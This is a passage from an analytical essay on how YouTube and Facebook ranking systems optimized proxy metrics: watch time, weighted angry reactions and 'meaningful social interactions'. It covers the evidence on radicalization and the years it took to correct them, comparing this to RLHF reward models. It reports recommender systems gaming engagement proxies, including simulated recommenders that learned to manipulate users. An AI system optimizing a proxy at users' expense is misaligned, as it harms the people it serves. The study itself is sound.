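A video that keeps people watching when they would rather stop produces no such evidence. In the two-selves model, a longer visit can mean that the content has improved or that people find it harder to stop. In its August 2012 post, YouTube considered only the first possibility and took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found.

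The same post explained that YouTube favoured videos that increased viewing time over "successive views" as well as in the next view. So YouTube was crediting a recommendation with what people watched afterwards, and simulated recommender systems learned to manipulate their users under that condition. But YouTube was considering a single visit, which is probably too short to change anyone's opinions much.

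### How YouTube predicted watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system Google's engineers had built by then. One neural network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and another ranks them by expected watch time. The ranking network uses a slightly modified version of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes or a no.

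Suppose the software has displayed similar videos to similar people $N$ times, and they have clicked $k$ times. Ordinary logistic regression treats every display as one example, labelled "clicked" or "not clicked", and learns the probability $p$ of a click. YouTube's version counts each clicked example $T_i$ times over, where $T_i$ is how long the person then watched. Examples without a click still count once. Training looks for the $p$ that minimizes

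$$L(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}T_i\log p-(N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds that the network learns:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}=\frac{\sum_i T_i/N}{1-k/N}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{1-P}$$

$\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the average watch time per display, counting displays without a click as zero, and $P$ is the share of displays that led to a click. If every weight were 1, the odds would be $k/(N-k)$, which is nearly the click rate. Weighting the clicks by viewing time therefore makes the model predict watch time instead of clicks. The denominator makes the result slightly too high, but *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) puts YouTube's click rate at around 1%, so the error is also about 1%.

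For example, if 1,000 displays lead to 10 clicks and each viewer watches for 300 seconds, the average watch time is 3 seconds per display. The network learns odds of 3,000/990, or about 3.03. In logistic regression the odds equal $e^z$, where $z$ is the network's raw output, so the software can rank videos by $e^z$.

The approximation holds only when the click rate is low. Zhan and colleagues work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that plays videos full-screen without waiting for a click. They count a view as positive if it lasts longer than 60% of views, which makes $P$ 0.4. The odds would then overstate watch time by two-thirds, so they correct the odds by multiplying them by $1-P$.

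Some invented figures show how much the choice of objective matters:

| Video | Click rate | Average viewing after a click | Clicks per 1,000 displays | Watch time per display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading knockout picture | 10% | 5 seconds | 100 | 0.5 seconds |
| Real footage of the fight | 4% | 2 minutes | 40 | 4.8 seconds |
| Long film claiming the fight was a conspiracy | 1% | 30 minutes | 10 | 18 seconds |

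Switching a system from maximizing clicks to maximizing watch time moves the misleading picture from first place to last and the film from last to first. This gets rid of the clickbait, as intended, but the film's rank doesn't depend on whether it is true or whether viewers are glad they watched it.

YouTube also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and surveys, but Covington and colleagues trained the network that picks candidates on completed views because the site had orders of magnitude more of those. They acknowledged that they rarely learned how satisfied a user was. As a precaution against the problem of averages, they used a fixed number of training examples per user, which kept a small group of very active viewers from dominating. For final decisions about a new model they relied on A/B tests that measured clicks, watch time and other forms of engagement, so the tests had much the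 same blind spot as the training.

### What watch time rewarded

Zhan and colleagues found that over 11 months, as Kuaishou optimized for watch time, its recommendations shifted steadily towards longer videos. People spend more minutes on long videos partly because the videos last longer, so a system trained on watch time may recommend a long video over a shorter one that suits the viewer better. Zhan and colleagues fixed this by predicting how a person's viewing time would compare with other people's on videos of similar length. The fix improved Kuaishou's viewing figures, so here too the company had a commercial reason to correct the error.

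Pew Research Center (2018), working from outside the company, found a similar pattern on YouTube. Its researchers followed chains of recommendations, choosing at random at each step. The starting videos averaged 9 minutes 31 seconds, and the fifth video in the chain averaged nearly 15 minutes. The recommended videos were also much more popular than the starting videos. Pew measured what YouTube recommended, and a 15-minute video may well be better than a 10-minute one.

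The complaints that made the news were about the content of videos. By its own account, YouTube noticed in 2015 that sensational tabloid videos were appearing on people's homepages and took steps to demote them. Advertisers began boycotting the site in March 2017 over the videos that appeared with their advertisements. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described how, after she watched Donald Trump's campaign videos, YouTube recommended white supremacist and Holocaust denial videos. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts that Bernie Sanders's videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, including one that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Tufekci suspected that YouTube might be among the century's most powerful means of radicalizing people. If more extreme videos keep people watching, a system that maximizes watch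 time will end up recommending them even if nobody intends it.

YouTube responded in January 2019 by announcing, in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false accounts of events such as 9/11. The change affected less than 1% of videos and began in the United States. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube could still recommend them to subscribers. Human evaluators judged samples of videos, and YouTube trained its software to imitate their judgements.

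This correction differed from the one in 2012, when YouTube could demote clickbait just by using a better measure of what viewers did. With borderline videos, it had to overrule its viewers, because people who watched a flat-earth film to the end seemed to have enjoyed it.

### The search for a better number

YouTube was also trying to replace watch time with a measure closer to what it wanted. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had introduced two new internal measures in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time spent on comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people watching. YouTube used such measures to decide how to pay staff and build software, but in April 2019 it had not yet settled how quality watch time would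 work.

A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube had already changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, objected that the audience of an extremist channel is usually delighted with it. The last five videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Asking people whether they are satisfied can reveal regret about time spent watching, but not harm from videos they enjoy. The scores can also be sabotaged, since crowds sometimes dislike a video to punish its creator.

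Goodrow's September 2021 post on YouTube's blog, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, explained the approach. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of the training to check the model's predictions.

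That model does much the same job as the reward model in RLHF. Testing it on held-out survey answers is a good way to check whether it predicts ratings, but does not check whether a high rating means the video did the viewer any good. Because the answers come only from people who fill in surveys, the test also cannot easily show how well the model predicts for people who don't.

Goodrow acknowledged both weaknesses in the older measures. He wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and that YouTube did not want people to regret their time. He also conceded that somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat, which is why YouTube lets its evaluators' judgements override the satisfaction scores on such topics. He denied that the company gains from bad content. When YouTube demoted salacious and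 tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them.

YouTube still combines many measures. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system used on YouTube that turns predictions of clicks and viewing time into a single score aimed at long-term satisfaction. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) reports that the model behind the suggestions beside a video made better predictions after engineers also trained it to predict whether people would continue watching, like, dislike or subscribe. According to OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a guide from a company that sells tools to video makers, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said in September 2026 that the signals have no fixed weights because their importance varies between people and from moment to moment.

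That leaves outsiders with less to examine than at X, which publishes its weights. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared YouTube's rankings with what people went on to watch, and could conclude only that topic similarity was at most one of many inputs. The researchers could not observe the ranking's objective.

### Did the recommendations radicalize people?

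The best-known evidence that they did is *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019). The team collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, which they sorted into mainstream media, two milder groups and the openly white-nationalist "alt-right". Tracing people through more than 72 million comments, they found that commenters consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. A large share of those commenting on alt-right videos had earlier commented on videos from the milder groups.

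The comments show that people moved, but people may move towards extreme videos for many reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at more than two million recommendations from May to July 2019 and found that the software led easily from one milder group to the other. It led to the alt-right only through suggested channels, not suggested videos. These recommendations were collected after YouTube's January change, so the earlier system may have behaved differently.

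Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, looked at what people watched. They used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans on a market-research panel from January 2016 to December 2019, with about 21.4 million video views, and labelled 974 political channels from far left to far right. They tested the radicalization claim in three ways:

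- **How people arrived.** Another YouTube video came immediately before 36% of far-right views. About 55% followed a link from another website, a search or a visit to YouTube's homepage. Left-wing videos followed another video more often, 40% of the time.
- **Whether viewing became more extreme during a visit.** In visits of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were no more common towards the end. Longer visits did not contain a larger share of them either.
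- **What people read elsewhere.** Members of YouTube's far-right audience were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that people's viewing mostly reflected tastes they already had. The far-right audience stayed at about 0.05% of users, but its share of all watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, and the time people spent on a typical far-right video rose from two minutes to three. A system trained on watch time would be expected to favour this sort of material, although the figures on how people arrived at the videos show no sign that it favoured the far right over other politics.

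The 36% figure may overstate the role of recommendations, because some people who watch one video after another choose the second themselves. But it leaves out the homepage, which YouTube fills largely with personalized recommendations. Adding the homepage brings the share to about 44%. The panel could also miss recommendations opened in a background tab, and it covered only desktop computers, while about twice as many people used YouTube on phones.

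For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded which videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended, for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. They used lists compiled by researchers and campaign groups to identify 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Only 3% of participants who did not subscribe to any of these channels watched a video from one of them after a recommendation. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of these channels, often through subscriptions or links from other sites.

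In a population of 100 million, three percent would be three million people. Most of them would have watched one or a few videos, possibly from Joe Rogan, whose channel accounted for over a fifth of the time spent on alternative channels. Chen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound.

Experiments with automated accounts have mostly found small effects too. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As accounts trained on very left-wing videos followed the recommendations, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79. For very right-wing accounts it moved from 0.77 to 0.79. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and others gave bots the viewing histories of real people and had some of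 them follow only YouTube's suggestions. On average, their viewing was less partisan than that of bots that copied what the people went on to watch.

Research findings on this question are mixed. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of the research, covered 23 studies of whether recommendations lead people to problematic videos. Fourteen implicated the recommender system, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it, though most of the studies ignored personalization. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that valid audits are harder than they look, because each choice of method involves trade-offs. Still, the studies that follow real viewers seem to me the better guide, and they make it unlikely that YouTube's software was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists.

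These studies leave much of the radicalization claim unrefuted, however. Chen and colleagues measured YouTube more than a year after the 2019 change, so a low figure might mean the correction had worked. They add that the most susceptible people may have been radicalized before then. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cover the earlier years, but they report averages and say their results reveal little about particular people. Nobody outside the company can now settle the question by running the experiments on the 2016 software, because YouTube has replaced it.

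YouTube's own figures also imply that its recommendations had been supplying some of the viewing of borderline videos. It reported that the 2019 change cut by 70% the time Americans spent on such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. YouTube did not publish how much of this viewing there had been before the change, and the figure leaves out subscribers, who did much of the watching according to Chen and colleagues.

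The audits were also not designed to test the simpler complaint that YouTube keeps people watching longer than they would like. Someone who watched cookery videos for three hours and wished they had stopped sooner would appear in every one of these datasets as a harmless viewer of mainstream content. Journalists and then researchers took up radicalization because it was alarming and because an outsider could label the channels. Regret has received far less attention, and it is harder to study from outside because the best evidence is in YouTube's surveys.

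### The two exploits compared

The lags below start in early 2011 for clickbait, when Goodrow's team was already maximizing clicks, and on 15 March 2012 for watch time. Misleading thumbnails probably appeared before early 2011, in which case the clickbait lags are too short.

| Stage | Clickbait on YouTube | Watch time on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 2011: under a year | 2015 for tabloid videos: about 3 years. 2018 for recommendations of extreme videos: about 6 years |
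| Measured | By March 2012: about a year | 2018 for longer videos, by Pew Research Center: over 6 years. 2019 for movement towards extreme channels, by Ribeiro and colleagues: over 7 years, with the cause disputed. Regretted viewing: **no published figure** |
| Corrected | March 2012: about a year, with further rounds later | 2016 for the use of satisfaction measures: about 4 years. January 2019 for borderline videos: nearly 7 years. Both partial |
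| Shown by outsiders | 2012, when anyone could click and check: about a year | **Never reached** for radicalization, which the main audits dispute, or for regretted viewing, which they did not test |
| Widely accepted | August 2012, when YouTube conceded it in public: about a year and a half | **Not settled**: many people believed the radicalization claim before anyone had tested it, and a verdict went against YouTube in 2026, about 14 years after the switch |

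## Outrage on Facebook: an exploit that staff noticed early and the company corrected late

Most of what outsiders know about YouTube's ranking is what the company chose to tell them, but for Facebook they also have leaked documents. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had worked on the company's Civic Integrity team, gave internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put the total at more than 1,300, including research reports, proposals, presentations and conversations between employees. Many are dated, so a reader can find out when somebody at Facebook first worried about a ranking rule and how long the rule lasted after that.

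### Five likes for an angry face

In February 2016 Facebook gave people five alternatives to the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. A year later it announced that these reactions would count in ranking. According to Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes*, the company had found that a reaction was a stronger sign than a like that somebody wanted to see that type of post, so it would weigh reactions "a little more". The Washington Post found in Haugen's documents that Facebook weighed them five times as much. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* adds that Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018 and eventually to zero.

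Suppose that one post gets 100 likes, and another gets 40 likes and 20 angry reactions. A like always counts for one point.

| Weight of an angry reaction | Post with 100 likes | Post with 40 likes and 20 angry reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (from 2017) | 100 | 140 |
| 4 (from 2018) | 100 | 120 |
| 1.5 (from early 2020) | 100 | 70 |
| 0 (from about October 2020) | 100 | 40 |

The angry post ranks first as long as the weight is above 3, so the 2018 cut would not have changed the order of these two posts. The real software uses predicted reactions and many other signals, but the weights push the ranking in the same direction.

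The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like. Facebook's formula nevertheless added points to a post for each angry face, and users had no way of knowing that their complaints would bring them more such posts. X's formula, by contrast, now subtracts points for a mute or a report.

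Some critics think the press made too much of this. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions started with the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the rule promoted far more posts that people loved than posts that angered them. Both points are good evidence that nobody at Facebook set out to make people angry. But that ratio is an average for the whole of Facebook, and it doesn't show what happened to particular kinds of post. In July 2020 staff reported that angry and haha reactions were highly prevalent on misinformation and toxic posts.

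### A new metric in just over a month

Likes, comments and reshares (posts that users pass on to their own friends) all fell during 2017, and some staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on the leak, quotes a data scientist who later admitted that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined". In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being, and presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on the site. He did not mention the fall in engagement.

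Facebook built the new ranking around a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Like YouTube's switch to watch time, the change replaced one proxy with another that was supposed to be closer to what users wanted. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report by Metz, describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 that explains how staff chose the metric's weights. They had decided on the goal in November and wanted to finish by the end of the year. In the note, staff asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to set the value of a like relative to a comment in little over a month.

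Facebook staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The staff also predicted how many more posts people would write in response to extra feedback, using experiments in which Facebook had steered a few more likes or comments towards some people's posts.

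The scale for the first half of 2018 gave one point for a like, and five for a reaction or for a reshare without any text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30 points, and a comment of about five different words qualified. Metz reports 15 points for accepting an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

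At these rates, comments mattered far more than emojis. Suppose the angry post in the example also draws ten significant comments from strangers, and the likes come from friends and count in full. Each comment is worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, so the ten add 90, more than the 80 points that the 20 angry reactions added at a weight of four. Even with the angry reaction at zero, the post now scores 130 and beats the post with 100 likes.

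The research behind the scale focused on people who post and people who respond. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the note does not mention asking users about the content of the posts. Someone who scrolled past a quarrel, felt worse and said nothing would not have affected the weights much.

Facebook disputes that it acted carelessly. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the company already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. She said that significant internal and external research had led to MSI, and that Facebook had run three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the scale set to various strengths. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from about October 2021, also says that research led to MSI and adds that the company kept refining the metric.

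Facebook did carry out the survey and the tests, though it did so in a hurried month. But tests of this kind are bad at finding the problem that followed. If only a small share of users get the new ranking, a newspaper's editors will hardly see a change in their traffic, and they have no reason to write different headlines. After a launch to everyone, they can see what now does well and produce more of it. So a test run in good faith could find no problem and still miss how publishers and politicians would respond, which led to most of the complaints.

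### The warnings

The earliest warning in the published documents came before the launch. In late 2017 an employee asked on an internal message board whether weighting each reaction as five likes would lead to more "controversial than agreeable content" (post reproduced in Nieman Lab, 2021). The employee reasoned that news of buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while a headline about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and five times the distribution. A colleague replied that this was possible.

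According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz quotes, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" through 2018, including daily users and revenue. The note also lists time spent among the gains, but Hagey and Horwitz of the Journal say it declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users during the summer of 2018, they found that many thought the quality of their feeds had gone down.

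That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but the post Peretti gave as his example had done well for the company.

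In November 2018 a Facebook researcher wrote a memo, *Does Facebook reward outrage?*, which reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The author looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This doesn't prove that nasty comments cause clicks, because a big controversial story would attract both. But either way, a publisher looking at its own figures would learn that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. The author compared the feed to fast food and wrote that the incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

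Political parties had also learned that negative posts worked better. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers relayed complaints from several European parties that the 2018 change had made politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told them similar things.

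Politicians have obvious reasons to blame Facebook for their own bad behaviour, and the Polish figure is one team's guess. But the complaints are more credible because they came from several countries and were unflattering to the people making them. Hagey and Horwitz quote an outside figure that is weaker evidence. The research firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but it started counting after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before MSI existed, and that dispute could account for much of the rise.

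In a 2021 memo to staff, Facebook argued that ranking on one platform cannot explain the polarization of whole societies, which in the United States began decades before social media. That is a reasonable point, and academic experiments on feeds have since examined it. But the Polish and Spanish parties had made a narrower complaint, that Facebook's formula rewarded them for being negative. Facebook did not dispute this in the memo, and even conceded that the change made people more likely to see posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views.

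### What happened to the proposed fixes

Staff proposed repairs to two parts of the system, the treatment of reshares and the weight of reactions, and both took years.

In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Figures from an internal study, quoted by Social Media Today, support the suggestion. After at least two reshares came 38% of views of link posts containing misinformation and 65% of views of photos containing misinformation, compared with about 20% of views of content from Facebook pages.

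Researchers then concentrated on a component called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further down the sharing chain would comment on it or reshare it, even when the person looking at it was unlikely to do either. In early tests, weakening the component for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

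Zuckerberg was judging a fix to MSI by its effect on MSI. Quarrels raise the metric, so a fix that reduced quarrels would lower it, and a more effective fix would lower it further. Facebook could also have judged the fix by its surveys, which had shown unhappiness with the feed since 2018.

Staff kept looking for evidence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated post from after the change for politics and health, announced a month-long test in most of the countries that the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. One per cent of users would be the control group and 3% would get one of three measures: slowing posts that were moving quickly from reshare to reshare, demoting posts that were two or more reshares deep, or dropping the downstream component for all subjects. The team intended the measures for crises and described all three as having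 "proven effects" on misinformation. It wanted to drop the component for all subjects because the software that identified political posts missed many of them in these countries. It also planned to track MSI and the number of visits as "core growth metrics". In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

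Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps. In 2018 it cut the weight to four likes, as The Week reports. The Hill reports that staff proposed reducing the value of reactions in 2019, but that the company dropped the idea at the last moment, and quotes an employee's explanation that "the voice of caution won out". The concern was about ranking people's emotions against each other. It has some merit, because people also respond with anger to corruption or police violence, and a company that discounts anger is making a political judgement. In early 2020 Facebook compromised by lowering all the reactions to 1.5 likes.

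In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to the Post's report as relayed by Nieman Lab. A July 2020 proposal called for cutting the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The staff who wrote it had also considered 0.5 and discussed with the communications department which figure would be "more externally defendable". Facebook announced the change internally in September and planned it for around 1 October.

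According to Nieman Lab, the company's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence after the change. Users were as active on Facebook as before, so the trade-off that managers had feared did not appear. But the weight had already fallen from 5 to 1.5 and "angry" was the least-used reaction, so the last cut was bound to have little effect on activity. The result doesn't show what an immediate cut from 5 to zero would have done in 2018. Nobody seems to have run that test, although it would have answered the employee's question from 2017.

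Some of Facebook's corrections also failed. When the software judged a post to be harmful, it could cut the post's score in half, which was enough to move most posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that still put them at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working". Anyone who only counted demoted posts would have thought the safeguard was working.

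### Where the time went

Facebook announced in February 2017 that reactions would count for more, but the public didn't learn how much more until about four years and eight months later. Staff needed only a small part of that time to notice the exploit.

| Step for the angry reaction | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing: the first known warning | February to late 2017 | under a year |
| Measuring: the link to misinformation and toxic posts | late 2017 to November 2019 | about 2 years |
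| Correcting: a weight of zero | November 2019 to about October 2020 | 11 months |
| Disclosing: the press publishes the weights | October 2020 to October 2021 | a year |

The first cut, to four likes, came before the measurement and was too small to matter much. For MSI's reward for outrage, the corresponding lags start in January 2018. Ten months later, Facebook's researchers had measured a link between negative comments and clicks. Changes for politics and health came after more than two years, and the wider tests on political posts came after more than three and a half.

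Facebook could act faster than this. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily Android users in India. They also found that the company could make up the loss by putting more recommended video in the feed. By the end of September, less than nine months after the launch, Facebook had adopted a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. The problem in India showed up in a number that managers already cared about, and the fix improved that number. Outrage improved the number, so someone had to argue for each fix that would reduce outrage.

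Users, publishers, political parties and Facebook's own researchers all pointed out the fault, and for years the company changed little. This is evidence against one premise of the 2022 reply to the forecast that people will notice misaligned chatbots. The reply assumed that companies fix visible faults because they lose customers over them. The Facebook case supports the forecast that people will notice, but counts against it if it also assumes that noticing quickly leads to action. Staff can be right about a product and still be overruled, as some of OpenAI's testers were before a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

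Secrecy made it harder for people outside Facebook to understand the problem. Nieman Lab recalls a 2019 report, published two years before the leak, which found that MSI had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns and that angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages. Outsiders could see this pattern on public pages, but they could not see that Facebook gave an angry face several times the weight of a like. The only official guidance was that reactions counted "a little more". Gizmodo reports that Haugen's lawyers told the SEC that Zuckerberg had misled investors in 2018 by presenting MSI as a move away from engagement. This is one side's accusation in a legal complaint, but the internal evidence about the decline in comments supports the part about his motives.

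### How much the leak can prove

One dated message is enough to show that somebody had noticed a problem by that date, but showing that the company knew takes much more. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook employee who had worked on harmful content warned that many of the documents are posts and comment threads from an internal version of Facebook where anyone could write about anything. By this account, much of what reporters called internal debate was people with no part in the decision procrastinating. Haugen's lawyers redacted most of the names and job titles, so a reader often can't tell an expert from a bystander.

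The documents therefore differ a good deal in their value as evidence. The 2017 question about emojis may have come from someone with no authority. Stepanov's memo is much better evidence about management, because she led the relevant team, had briefed Zuckerberg herself and was telling colleagues what to do next. However, his side of the conversation is missing. Notes announcing new weights should be better still, but journalists have reported different numbers from them. Techdirt writes that only the angry reaction lost value in 2018, whereas Metz reports that all the reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. They also disagree about the other reactions' final weights.

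The way the documents were selected is a bigger problem. Haugen had worked on the team whose job was to find harm, and she chose documents to support a complaint. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, call the record "unfiltered, if fragmented", but their own release omits two parts of a series of notes on MSI because they contain sensitive information. Harvard's public archive has more than 800 documents, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, but they come from the same leak. In New America's *Meta's Missteps*, a later study of the leaked material, employees often blame a culture of reacting to crises. One engineer defined the company's idea of better engineering as "making something poorly, then coming back to fix it later". Such criticism is probably overrepresented in the leak, since contented engineers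 would have had less reason to write about the company's culture and Haugen would have had less reason to copy what they wrote.

Above all, the leak contains the warnings that came true and very few that did not. If Facebook's employees raised hundreds of worries a year and most proved unfounded, a manager in 2017 had little reason to act on the one about emojis. That is probably the best defence of the company's response in the first two years. It does not cover the 11 months after November 2019, when the company had its own measurements and was still deciding how much weight to give the angry reaction.

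## Why outside proof and public acceptance took so long

Facebook's staff could read the ranking formula, see how people responded to it and change the feed for 1% of users. Outside researchers could do none of this. The 2021 leak gave them some of the company's figures, but not the feed's effect on people's politics or lives. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds, and for years only the platforms could easily run one.

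Even a platform can't supply the ideal comparison group, which would be people the feed has never affected. A voter who has never opened Facebook still reads newspapers that write headlines to suit it, and listens to politicians who have learned what it rewards. Let $Y(d,s)$ stand for a person's hostility towards the opposing party, where $d$ is 1 if the person has an algorithmic feed and 0 if not, and $s$ is the share of everybody else who has one. Then the full effect of the algorithm is

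$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\underbrace{\big[Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)\big]}_{\text{own-feed effect}}+\underbrace{\big[Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)\big]}_{\text{spillover}}$$

Experiments that take the algorithm away from a few thousand people measure only how a person's own feed affects them. Like a company's A/B tests, they miss the spillover, which is the effect of other people's algorithmic feeds on someone who doesn't have one.

### What Twitter's ranking picked out

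Studying what a feed selects is easier, because an outsider only has to compare the feed with an alternative. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this for Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, to separate the algorithm's choices from the person's own choice of whom to follow. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and, for each one, rated the author's emotions and their own and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

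The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference relative to the typical spread of the ratings. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. The gap in anger was largest for political tweets, at 0.75. After reading the selected tweets, people felt slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side.

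The algorithm's tweets made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness than the newest tweets did. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because Twitter tests its rankings for whether people come back, and a pleasant feed ought to bring people back. Readers rated the algorithm's tweets marginally higher than the newest ones (0.06), but they rated its political tweets lower (−0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so its usage figures did not reveal their dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

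The team then ranked the same tweets by stated preference, keeping the ten that each person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer insults aimed at the reader's own. Insults aimed at the other side were about as common as before. So if Twitter had used surveys to correct its ranking, it would have caught the hostility that annoyed people but missed the hostility they agreed with. However, the team had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote.

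The audit covers one moment and measures feelings immediately after each tweet. The algorithm also influenced its comparison feed, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### Switching the algorithm off

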